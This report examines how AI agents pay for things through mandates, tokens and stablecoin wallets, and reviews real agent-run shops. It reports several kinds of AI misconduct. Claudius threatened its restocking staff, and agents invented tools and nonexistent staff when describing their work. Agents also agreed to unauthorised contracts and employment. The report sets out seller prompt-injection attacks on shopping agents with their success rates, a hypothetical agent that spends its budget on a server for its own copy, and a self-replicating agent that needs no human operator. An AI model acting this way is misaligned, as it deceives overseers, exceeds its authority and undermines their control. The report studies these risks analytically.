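Under this mandate the agent could restock the shop for a year without asking again. It couldn't rent a server, because the wallet would reject a payment to the cloud company, which isn't an allowed payee. In this case a payment record does contain a fact missing from the shop's accounts. But if the owner left out the list of payees, the agent could also rent the server under the same mandate.

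Restocking also shows why standing authority tends to become broad. The cart must match AP2's list of permitted items exactly, including quantities. That works for buying a pair of shoes but not for restocking a kiosk that sells more crisps one week and more chocolate the next. The owner would probably omit the item list and let the agent buy anything the wholesaler sells. If the wholesaler also sold computers, the mandate would allow the agent to buy them.

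AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the task needs, and its sample mandate lasts an hour. It also recommends that the shopping agent notify its user of purchases made in her absence and let her manage active mandates. Because these are only recommendations, a year-long mandate with no notifications would still be valid under AP2. That doesn't settle whether the mandate counts in law as permission for every purchase made under it.

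### What the records prove

A tax inspector or investigator who obtained all the records of the shoe purchase could learn the following:

| Question | ACP and Shared Payment Token | AP2, owner present | AP2, owner absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which card paid? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What was the spending limit? | Yes, as set by the agent | The exact price | Yes, as approved by the owner |
| What did the agent buy? | Yes, from the shop's checkout session | Yes, from the signed checkout | Yes, from the signed checkout |
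| Did the owner approve this cart? | Only the platform's own logs could show it | Yes, if the trusted surface worked properly | No, only conditions that the cart met |
| Why did the agent choose these goods? | No | No | No |
| What are the goods for? | No | No | No |

An investigator might not get all the records from one place, because AP2 splits them for privacy. The shop receives the Checkout Mandate, while the wallet and the card network receive the Payment Mandate. The wallet can see a hash and that $45 is going to a shoe shop, but it doesn't need to see what is being bought. In a dispute, the parties can put the two mandates and their receipts together, and matching hashes show that they belong to the same purchase. The specification leaves it to others to decide how long to keep the records and who must hand them over.

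Neither system requires the agent to say why it is buying something. This hardly matters for shoes, but it does for computing power. Suppose the owner's open mandate lets the agent pay a cloud company up to $50 a month, because the shop needs a website. The agent could spend $20 on the website and $30 on a server for a copy of itself. Both payments would meet her conditions and carry valid signatures, and the signed checkout might describe each as "virtual server, one month". To stop the second payment, a bank would need to know what was running on the server, and only the cloud company might know that.

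### Sellers who mislead the agent

The record can differ from what the owner wanted even if the agent has no purposes of its own. A language model reads the seller's product descriptions, and a seller can write them to influence the model. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in text that the model will read. AP2's designers accept that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", and they treat every agent as a potential attacker. They rely on the conditions in the mandates to keep the worst possible loss "strictly bounded".

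In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a shopping agent built to the first version of AP2. They used text from outside the conversation to change how the agent ranked products and got it to reveal another user's data. They argued that the mandates protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning that leads to it. The test consisted of only ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes, on one Google model.

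Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, built a much larger test with 1,544 scenarios. They assumed an honest user and a dishonest seller who controlled nothing but the text of a product listing. On the inexpensive Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default, they measured three attacks:

| What the seller's text made the agent do | Success rate |
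|---|---|
| Look up another user's payment methods | 90% |
| Build a cart that didn't match what the user had seen | 56% |
| Choose a more expensive product from those on display | 73.3% |

The first attack bypasses the mandates because the agent requests payment methods from the wallet before any cart exists. The attack exposes a description such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not a usable card number.

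Using a better model doesn't reliably stop the third attack, because the attack contains no instruction for the model to refuse. The seller adds a factual claim about stock or about how one product relates to another, and the agent draws the conclusion. If the shoe shop's listing stated that the $45 pair was a discontinued version of the $60 pair, an agent might reasonably buy the $60 pair. Human shoppers fall for this too. The attack worked to some extent on all seventeen Google models in the study, on three unrelated agent frameworks and on Google's consumer assistant. Of two models from other companies, one fell for it only 1.2% of the time, so training can probably help. But Louck and colleagues found that neither a model's price, its maker nor its general ability predicted whether it would resist.

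How much the owner could lose depends on the conditions in her open mandate. If it lists only the $45 pair and caps the price at $50, the shop's software and the wallet should both reject a $60 pair. If it allows either pair and caps the price at $80, the agent can buy the $60 pair with a valid mandate. AP2's promise of a bounded loss therefore holds as long as someone sets tight conditions, which leave the agent less to decide.

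Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the person present created mandates with no conditions, and that AP2's software treated an empty list of conditions as having no violations. The sample agent for purchases made in the person's absence did limit the payee and the amount. A person who is present sees the cart before she approves it, which makes the omission less serious. But the agent chose what is in the cart, and she may never learn that a misleading sentence led it to rule out the cheaper pair.

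Louck and colleagues also built a defence that ties each request for payment methods to the user who started the session and compares every item in the cart with the listing that the user saw. This blocked the first two attacks without stopping any legitimate purchases. It couldn't detect the third, because the cart was consistent with the listing. For that attack, the defence prompts the user to confirm spending that she hadn't clearly approved. This works only while she is available to answer, so it doesn't help much with standing authority.

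Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2 more broadly. They catalogued 48 threats, rated eight of them high-risk in at least one system configuration, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight, along with countermeasures. Much like the other two groups, they concluded that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the information the agent used. They ran the attacks on a system they had built themselves, so the results show that such attacks are possible but don't measure how often they happen to shoppers.

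Another weakness of AP2 is that the mandatory part of its safeguard against double spending depends on the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. An agent that holds a $50 mandate for one pair of shoes might try to use it at two shops at once. The specification requires the agent to wait for one shop's rejection before trying another. Wallets, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to.

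ACP's agents read the same kind of product listings, and a misled one would request a token for whatever price it had accepted.

### Who uses these systems

OpenAI was the first to use ACP, in a ChatGPT feature called Instant Checkout. Fortune (2025) reported that the feature started with sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy and that more than a million merchants on the online shop platform Shopify were to follow "soon". ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time.

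Few of those merchants had joined by early March 2026, when Shopify's president told investors that only about a dozen of the company's merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Walmart had offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout since November 2025. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reported that shoppers who could buy inside the chat did so at roughly a third of the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's website. Walmart ended the trial and put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, where shoppers pay through Walmart's system.

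OpenAI dropped the original feature on 24 March. In a statement quoted by The Keyword, it blamed a lack of flexibility and said merchants would use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products. People involved with the project told Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026) that the feature didn't drive sales. Users were researching products in ChatGPT and buying them elsewhere.

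The protocol has continued since the feature ended. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* page now credits Meta as a co-developer and lists a specification dated 17 April 2026. Other payment companies, including Adyen and Worldpay, also support delegated payments, although Worldpay restricts them to customers who pay by card as guests. This support shows that sellers could accept these tokens, but it doesn't show that many shoppers use them.

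OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Its agents can pay without seeing the card details, and every purchase requires a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Businesses can accept the payments with their existing systems, as long as their websites and fraud filters don't block the agents. Only adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States can use the wallet, and they must authorise each purchase, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). The snack-shop owner could use it to buy her shoes, but she couldn't let an agent restock her kiosk unattended for a year.

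AP2 has progressed further as a standard than as a product. In April 2026 Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents the transfer as a way to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. The same day, Google released version 0.2, which supports purchases made when the person is absent. Google also donated Verifiable Intent, a tamper-proof log of the actions users authorise, which it developed with Mastercard. FIDO working groups are now continuing the standardisation.

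Shops can add AP2 to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a broader standard for online shopping through agents. In the August 2026 version of UCP, mandates remain optional and take effect only when both the shop and the shopping platform support them. AP2's developers have also published sample code for card payments and for x402, a protocol that lets software pay in stablecoins. But Aviv and colleagues looked for a complete public deployment of AP2 to test in 2026 and found none. Signed standing authority for card purchases therefore still existed mostly as specifications and sample code, while OpenAI's working product required a person to approve every payment.

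## How agents pay from wallets of their own: x402 and machine payments

Software already makes millions of payments a month that no person approves, using stablecoins rather than cards. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to stay worth a fixed amount of a currency, usually one US dollar. Its owner keeps it at an address on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and can send it to any other address without a bank. Most of these payments use x402, an open protocol that lets software pay for a web request, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025.

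x402 is named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which engineers reserved in 1997 for a time when people would pay for web pages one at a time. Card fees made small payments uneconomic, so the code went unused and the web relied on advertising. According to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026), a foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, has managed x402 since July 2026.

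### An x402 payment, step by step

Suppose the snack shop's agent wants a weather forecast before it decides how many cold drinks to order, and a forecasting company charges 2 cents for one. Following Coinbase's *How x402 Works*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent asks the company's server for the forecast, using the same kind of request that a browser sends to fetch a page.
2. The server replies "402 Payment Required" and gives its terms: 2 cents in USDC, a dollar stablecoin from the company Circle, along with the address to pay and the blockchain to use.
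3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move 2 cents to that address.
4. The agent sends the request again with the authorisation attached.
5. The server checks the authorisation, usually through a facilitator, a service that verifies payments and submits them to the blockchain.
6. The server prepares the forecast. The facilitator submits the payment and typically covers the network's fee.
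7. Once the blockchain confirms the transfer, the server sends the forecast and a record of the settlement.

All this takes a few seconds. The facilitator can't raise the price or redirect the money, because the signature covers both the amount and the recipient. The protocol doesn't require the shop's agent to have an account with the forecasting company, or the company to know whose agent it is serving.

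### Who holds the key

A wallet is software that keeps the private key for a blockchain address and signs payments with it. Anyone who can use the key can spend the money. A wallet company may hold the key and sign at the agent's request, or the owner's own program may hold it where the language model can't access it. The agent may also have direct access to the key, in which case the model, or a stranger who tricks it, can send the whole balance anywhere.

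If the agent can't access the key, ordinary software can check each payment before signing it. Coinbase's Spend Permissions feature, for example, lets an owner allow withdrawals up to a fixed amount per period, such as $20 a week, and revoke the permission later. Coinbase's policies for developers' wallets can cap a single payment or restrict who may receive one. Some wallets still ask a person to approve payments. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* treats this as the main obstacle to autonomous spending. The time an owner spends checking a 2-cent payment can be worth more than the payment itself.

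These limits are set in the wallet, and x402 works without them. The forecasting company's server checks that the payment is valid, not that the shop's owner would have wanted it. She can also limit her losses by putting only $20 in the wallet, but this caps spending only while no other money comes in.

### The Machine Payments Protocol

Stripe and Tempo, a startup with its own blockchain for stablecoin payments, launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) on 18 March 2026. An MPP payment begins like an x402 payment. According to Stripe's *MPP*, the server responds to the agent's request with a 402 code and payment details, and the agent authorises the payment and repeats the request. The agent then receives what it paid for, with a receipt.

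MPP differs from x402 mainly in the payment methods it supports. Visa (2026) extended MPP to card payments on the day the protocol launched, so a seller can use it for both cards and stablecoins. The payment method matters to investigators because they can trace a card payment to a bank and its customer.

MPP also settles stablecoin payments in two ways, according to documentation from the blockchain data company Dune. In a "charge", each request produces its own payment on the blockchain. In a "session", the agent puts money in escrow, the two sides track usage off the blockchain, and they settle later. If an agent asked a service 1,000 questions at a fifth of a cent each, the ledger would show 1,000 payments with charges. With a session, the agent might set aside $5, and the ledger would show the deposit, a $2 settlement and a $3 refund. Sessions save fees, but an investigator trying to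 learn what each question cost would need the seller's records.

### Why a ban is harder to apply to wallets

Every card is tied to a person or company whose identity a bank has checked, but an x402 payment shows only two addresses, an amount and a time. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, describes problems beyond the missing names. Public registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but most participants don't use them. Nobody reviews a payment after the agent signs it and before it settles. The payments are also so small and frequent that they fall below nearly every threshold for value and exceed nearly every threshold for number, so controls designed for human customers don't work on them.

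Anyone can read the ledger, which gives it one advantage over bank records. An investigator can trace deposits back to an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency and usually checks its customers' identities. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced the first deposits into three suspicious wallets to the exchanges Binance and Gate. But the trail may end at a wallet company that funds thousands of customers' agents from one account. Only that company would know which agent belonged to which customer.

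A government could also put pressure on Circle, which can freeze USDC at an address. By Hodge's count, 99.6% of the value on x402 moved in USDC. Another option is to put pressure on facilitators, which submit payments to the blockchain. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) found that in August 2026, twenty wallets submitted nine in ten of the payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built. One wallet had funded all twenty in identical instalments, but Bitquery couldn't work out who owned it. A regulator could ask the operator of these wallets to identify its customers, but it would first have to find the operator. Sellers can also submit payments to the blockchain themselves, so a strict facilitator might lose business.

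Wallets also remove a barrier to earning. A business must open a merchant account to accept cards, but a blockchain address can receive money as soon as it exists. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes two ways for a customer to pay an agent through x402. The customer can pay the agent's declared wallet directly, or pay into a shared escrow contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the money and later releases it to an address recorded for the job. That address usually isn't one that an agent has declared in the public registry, so somebody who monitored only x402 payments to declared wallets would miss the income from escrow.

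FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reported on a breakdown of x402 payments on Base by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. The largest category was inference (running a model), followed by data and search. An agent buys computing power when it buys 8 cents' worth of code from another company's model, and also when it pays for the next hour of the model it runs on itself. A ban on agents buying computing power would therefore apply to the largest category of these purchases. A narrower rule about renting servers would not cover most of them, because inference doesn't give the agent a place to install a copy.

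### How much money moves

The sums are small. Visa, working with the analytics company Artemis, counted about $15.0 million over 109.6 million x402 transactions up to 21 April 2026, after removing identified test payments and "wash" payments that people make to themselves to inflate activity. The average was about 14 cents. MPP handled $25,000 over 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks, or about 22 cents each. Visa also says the average payment on both systems is a fraction of a cent, which its own totals contradict. It may have meant the typical payment, since a few large transfers can raise the average.

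Visa and Artemis later put the adjusted x402 total at $19 million, with roughly 4,000 wallets accounting for about 90% of it, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*.

Chainalysis found more than 138 million payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, more than 87% of them under 10 cents, Grigera Naón reported. In June, crypto.news had reported, also citing Chainalysis, that payments above $1 had grown from about 49% to 95% of the value. The two findings are compatible. If an agent makes 99 payments of one cent and one of $20, the $20 payment is 1% of its transactions but about 95% of its spending. A rule that exempted payments under $1 would therefore exclude most transactions but still cover most of the money.

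Other counts range from a few hundred thousand payments to nearly 200 million. CoinDesk's *Crypto rails become default payment layer for AI agents, report says* gives an estimate by the trading firm Keyrock. A later update to *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts payments through a single contract on Base.

| Count | Period and scope | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to April 2026, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
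| Keyrock | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026, Base only | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026, three blockchains | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| *Web3 x AI Agents* | November 2025 to September 2026, one contract | 432,913 | $130,171 | 30 cents |
| Bitquery | August 2026 alone, five blockchains | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion | $142 |

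Much of the disagreement arises because nothing on the blockchain marks a payment as x402. The request and the 402 reply travel over the web, and the ledger records only a signed transfer of a kind that people also use for other purposes. Ling and colleagues found $772 million in such transfers on Base in the period they studied, of which known facilitators submitted only $44.1 million. Including all USDC transfers from every address that ever submitted such a transfer would have brought the total to $42 billion. Bitquery used a broad definition, and 88% of its August total passed through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains, an activity unrelated to agents.

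Many of the payments are also fake, or at least not purchases. Because facilitators cover the network fees, a wallet can pay itself millions of times for almost nothing. The three wallets that Ling and colleagues traced to exchanges paid themselves 27 million times, then stopped within two seconds of each other. The researchers estimate that reproducing the entire payment count on Base would cost about $356,000 in fees, which the facilitators would pay. An early surge in payments came from PING, a joke cryptocurrency that people could get only by paying through x402.

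Ling and colleagues sorted the Base payments by whether the money reached anyone outside the group of wallets that sent it. They classed 21% as fictitious because the money never left a wallet or a closed group. Another 64% stayed within groups of wallets that shared a source of funds or a telltale pattern in their addresses. Some of these payments may be genuine, since some of the groups may be companies that run wallets for real customers. The remaining 15% went to recipients outside any group the researchers could identify. The genuine total could be anywhere from $187,861, the amount that demonstrably reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue, to $20.3 million.

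Even a genuine purchase may not involve an AI agent, since a simple script on a timer leaves the same record. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that looked agentic, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months. The test treats varied prices as a sign of an agent, so it would miss an agent that buys the same forecast every morning. Bitquery used a looser test, based mostly on price, and excluded two repetitive streams of payments that made up 83% of the total, which left about 2.2 million payments a month.

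Whether agents can fund themselves depends more on what individual sellers earn than on the total. The median address that took payments on Base in August collected $2.50 that month, which wouldn't cover the snack shop's model fees for a morning. Fewer than 6% of the addresses that had taken a payment in July took another in August, though 97% of those that had received at least 1,000 payments were still trading.

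Owners seem to supply most of the money. A developer funds the wallet and the agent spends without asking again, an arrangement Grigera Naón calls an allowance. The median wallet now makes its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit, down from 73 days in late 2025. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days, which suggests developers are topping them up for continuing work. This isn't proof, because a deposit from the owner and a payment from a customer can look the same on the ledger.

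### Opening a cloud account with permission

An agent can now rent computing power without deceiving anyone. Since 30 April 2026, agents have been able to open accounts with Cloudflare, which hosts websites and runs other people's software on its servers. They can also start a paid subscription, register a web address and put a program online (Cloudflare, 2026). The service works through Stripe Projects, which was in open beta at launch.

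Suppose the snack shop's owner wants a website. She signs in to Stripe and tells her agent to build one. The agent looks through a catalogue of services and chooses Cloudflare. Stripe vouches for her identity, and Cloudflare creates an account for her or, if she already has one, asks her to grant access. Cloudflare then issues a credential that the agent can use to deploy the site, and Stripe supplies a payment token so that the agent never sees her card number. The only other things she has to do are accept Cloudflare's terms of service and, if Stripe doesn't have a card for her, add one when the agent asks.

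An agent using Stripe Projects works under its owner's identity, so it can skip the sign-up and identity checks that the UK AI Security Institute tested models on. This helps accountability, because the owner holds the account and can close it. It also gives an agent that wanted a server for its own purposes a legitimate way to get one.

By default, Stripe limits an agent to spending $100 a month with each provider, though the owner can raise the limit. This is low enough to prevent a disaster, but an agent that used ten providers could spend $1,000 a month. Stripe's page for the service already features providers including the hosting company Vercel and the database company Neon. If a suitable server cost $2 an hour, $100 would pay for 50 hours, long enough to start a copy of the agent but not to keep it running all month.

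Cloudflare will let any platform with signed-in users take Stripe's role. For example, a company that sells a coding agent could open Cloudflare accounts for its customers with a single request from its software. Cloudflare would then rely on what that company knew about its customers, which might be only an email address.

### An agent that is supposed to pay for itself

Conway, a project by the entrepreneur Sigil Wen, goes further by trying to remove the owner. Its software, the Automaton, is an open-source template for an agent that must earn enough to keep running. The description Conway published with the code calls it a "self-improving, self-replicating, sovereign AI agent" and adds "No human operator required." The agent is meant to own the machine it runs on. The product is close to the acquisition loop described earlier.

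According to the cryptocurrency newsletter Bankless, Conway combined x402, agent wallets and a timer that wakes the agent at intervals, all of which already existed. Conway added a rule connecting them, under which the agent checks its balance along with its tasks, economises when money runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. To keep running, the agent buys computing power from the Conway Cloud service, without a person opening an account or approving the purchase. BestHub's *Web 4.0* describes an agent that holds its own private key, pays in USDC without an identity check, rents servers and uses commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6.

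There is little evidence that an Automaton can support itself. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reported that Wen, in a February 2026 interview, described thousands of agents already running, some of them using up $1,000 of server credits within minutes. Using up credits doesn't show that an agent can earn enough to cover its costs. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, published under the name Tiphis and written in the voice of an agent, describes more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud, paid for in USDC. If it is accurate, an agent can pay its hosting bill from a wallet for at least that long, but the money may have come from a large first deposit rather than from the agent's earnings.

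The only figures that include both costs and earnings come from the blog samiopenlife, and they describe an agent that may not have used Conway. The agent spent $2,370 in 79 days, about $30 a day, and earned $50, so it could keep running only while someone was willing to cover its losses. It tried publishing articles and bidding for jobs, but platforms suspended its accounts or rejected its bids, and within 40 days all five of its sources of income had failed.

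People still control the services that Conway's agents depend on. The company keeps those services closed and runs them itself, as the cryptocurrency exchange OKX points out. Wen wrote in an update to the project's description that he had bought more servers for Conway Cloud. So a person owns the machines, and Conway could switch off an Automaton there even if its wallet were full. If the Automaton runs on a commercial model, the model's developer could also cut off its access. A new Automaton of this kind is another copy of the scaffold with a wallet and a rented server, while the model's weights stay with the developer.

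Anyone can also download the code and run it on their own computer. An Automaton run that way, with a model whose weights are public, wouldn't depend on either company. The computer's owner could still stop the agent by unplugging the computer, unless the agent had earned enough to rent another one.

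## Project Vend: an AI running a real shop

Most of the agents with wallets described so far are funded by their owners' deposits. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a small company that tests AI systems, tested whether an agent could earn money by running a shop. A Claude model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers in Anthropic's offices. The shop lost money in the first phase, in 2025, and did much better in the second. In 2026 Andon Labs put AI managers in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and neither has made a profit.

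### Phase one: a fridge, some baskets and an iPad

The first shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in Anthropic's San Francisco office, under the nickname Claudius. Andon Labs had already tested models on a simulated vending business and wanted to see how they would manage a physical one.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* includes part of the agent's instructions. They begin "You are the owner of a vending machine" and set the task of generating profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers. The agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The published version has a placeholder where the starting balance would be. Claudius could use:

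- a web search tool, for finding products;
- an email tool, for contacting wholesalers and for asking Andon Labs' staff to restock or inspect the machine at an hourly fee;
- a place to keep notes on balances and expected cash flow, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once;
- the messaging service Slack, for talking to customers;
- the price settings on the iPad.

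The email tool couldn't send real emails. Andon Labs, which ran the experiment, played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, so the agent thought it was ordering from a real supplier.

Claudius was good at finding unusual products and refused requests for dangerous ones, but it handled money badly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others asked for them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

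Claudius also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. It blamed a lack of good business tools and the model's training as a helpful assistant, and expected better tools and smarter models to fix many of the failures.

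On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, who doesn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after it noticed that the date was April Fool's Day and made up a meeting with Anthropic's security team to explain its behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. The threat is more relevant to control than the better-known blazer, because the restocking staff were among the people who could stop the shop. Claudius couldn't have carried out the threat, however, because it had no way to email another supplier.

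### Seven machines and a one-dollar Cybertruck

By late August, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, and had tried six language models as their managers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported total sales of more than $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in to help.

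One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, launched a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1 and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 from that credit. After someone asked whether the shop could afford these deals, the agent estimated its costs at $493,345 against $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

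Customers could persuade these agents to give up almost anything, whereas people who worry about resource acquisition fear an AI system that gathers too much. Andon Labs looked for power-seeking and found agents trying to enter new markets and win more customers, as the task implied, but none that refused maintenance or shutdown or tried to collect customers' sensitive information. The company's staff read almost every customer conversation, and other language models scanned the rest of the agents' output, including notes that Andon Labs had told the agents were private. Most businesses would not pay for such close supervision. The finding is also weak evidence about more capable models. An agent that sees nothing wrong with pricing a Cybertruck at one dollar is unlikely to be planning an escape, and Andon Labs conceded that a more capable one could hide its motives from this kind of monitoring.

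Some agents also gave false accounts of how the business worked. One, running on GPT-5, described a nonexistent tool that logged into Andon Labs' Amazon account and filled a shopping cart for a person to approve. When an employee questioned this, the agent supplied the tool's name and a list of its inputs. Another agent said that a pricing team reviewed every price change, and named four people who did not exist, including a compliance officer. An investigator could not rely on an agent's account of who had authorised a transaction.

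### Phase two: better tools and an AI boss

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers the next phase. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic did not train a model for the job or add new defences against manipulation. It gave Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, an inventory system that showed what each item had cost, a web browser, and a way to create payment links so customers could pay before the shop ordered anything. The business also expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to Anthropic's offices in New York and London.

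Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a simple rule. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting them. Its quotes then had higher prices and longer delivery times, but were more realistic. Neither report says what the models cost to run, so the improvement doesn't show that the shop could have covered that cost.

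Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. In one message it announced a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, reported $2,649.20 so far, and miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of a sale. Cash rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. On some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business may have started making money despite Cash's management.

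Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they had many of the same blind spots. This is a concern for anyone who hopes to use one AI system to approve another's spending. Each decision would have two approvals on record, but a customer's argument that worked on Claudius would have a good chance of working on Cash too. A third agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered branded merchandise, did better. Anthropic thinks giving an agent a separate job helped more than adding a supervisor.

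After Anthropic's employees got bored of tricking the shop, the company let Wall Street Journal reporters try. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire inventory, and the shop went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A shop that does well with honest customers can still fail quickly when people try to trick it.

### Three mistakes that people caught

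Three incidents in phase two concern what an agent may do on a business's behalf, and two of them would probably have broken the law.

In the first, an engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Cash welcomed the idea and proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between the market price and the agreed price. If onions had then cost 80 cents a pound, the shop would have owed the engineer $60. This is a futures contract, and the United States has banned onion futures since 1958. Another employee happened to know about the law, and Cash called off the deal.

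In the second, an employee reported shoplifting. Claudius offered to hire the employee as its security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone, Claudius replied that the job would need the CEO's approval anyway.

The last was a vote to name the new CEO agent. One employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name. Claudius then confused naming the CEO with choosing one, and declared that an employee called Mihir was now in charge. Anthropic's overseers had to take control back and give it to Cash.

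Claudius still had no way to pay suppliers, so that it would always check with a person before buying. That safeguard would not have caught the onion contract when the agents agreed to it, because nobody had to buy anything until January. It would not have caught the $50,000 in store credit either. The agents could make promises freely, and a business can get into trouble through its promises as well as its spending.

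### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Anthropic has published reports on these two phases. In June 2026 Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that after six months the office machine had done "so well that it started to become a bit boring". Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that he doubted people could do much better. Petersson gave no figures, and in August 2025 his company had reported no meaningful profit anywhere. He also said that agents do best in simple businesses, and the results from the company's larger shops support this.

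Andon Market opened on Union Street in San Francisco in April 2026. Its manager, Luna, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs leased the premises for three years and gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna's only instruction was to set up a profitable shop there. Luna designed the brand, commissioned a mural, hired staff and stocked the shelves with books, candles, prints and games.

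By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. At that pace the remaining money would last about seven more months, though the early losses probably included one-time setup costs. A reporter from SFGate found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that revenue was far below the cost of the AI model alone. In Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* (2026), an employee said it was the easiest job he had ever had because his boss was "a damn near non-entity".

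Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages Andon Café in Stockholm. The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks, but less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026). Much of the money had gone on setup, and some of the rest on ingredients the café couldn't use. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes to replace the fresh ones in sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

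The café drew 50 to 80 curious customers a day at first, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the model's fees equalled or exceeded the takings, even before paying for coffee, rent and baristas.

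Neither business is close to covering its costs, so neither produces the surplus that the acquisition loop needs. The models are only part of the reason. Few human managers could make a profit from a shop that sold so little, and a physical shop has rent and staff costs that an agent selling software or research online would not. The results are better evidence about how well AI systems run shops than about whether an AI system could cover its costs by other means.

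### What the agents controlled

The agents acquired money, stock, suppliers and customers, and they also acquired staff at Andon Market. They had much less control over the things that would let a business keep running without its owner.

| Resource | Project Vend | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|
| Takings | Claudius set prices and, in phase two, created payment links | Luna sets prices and handles sales at the till |
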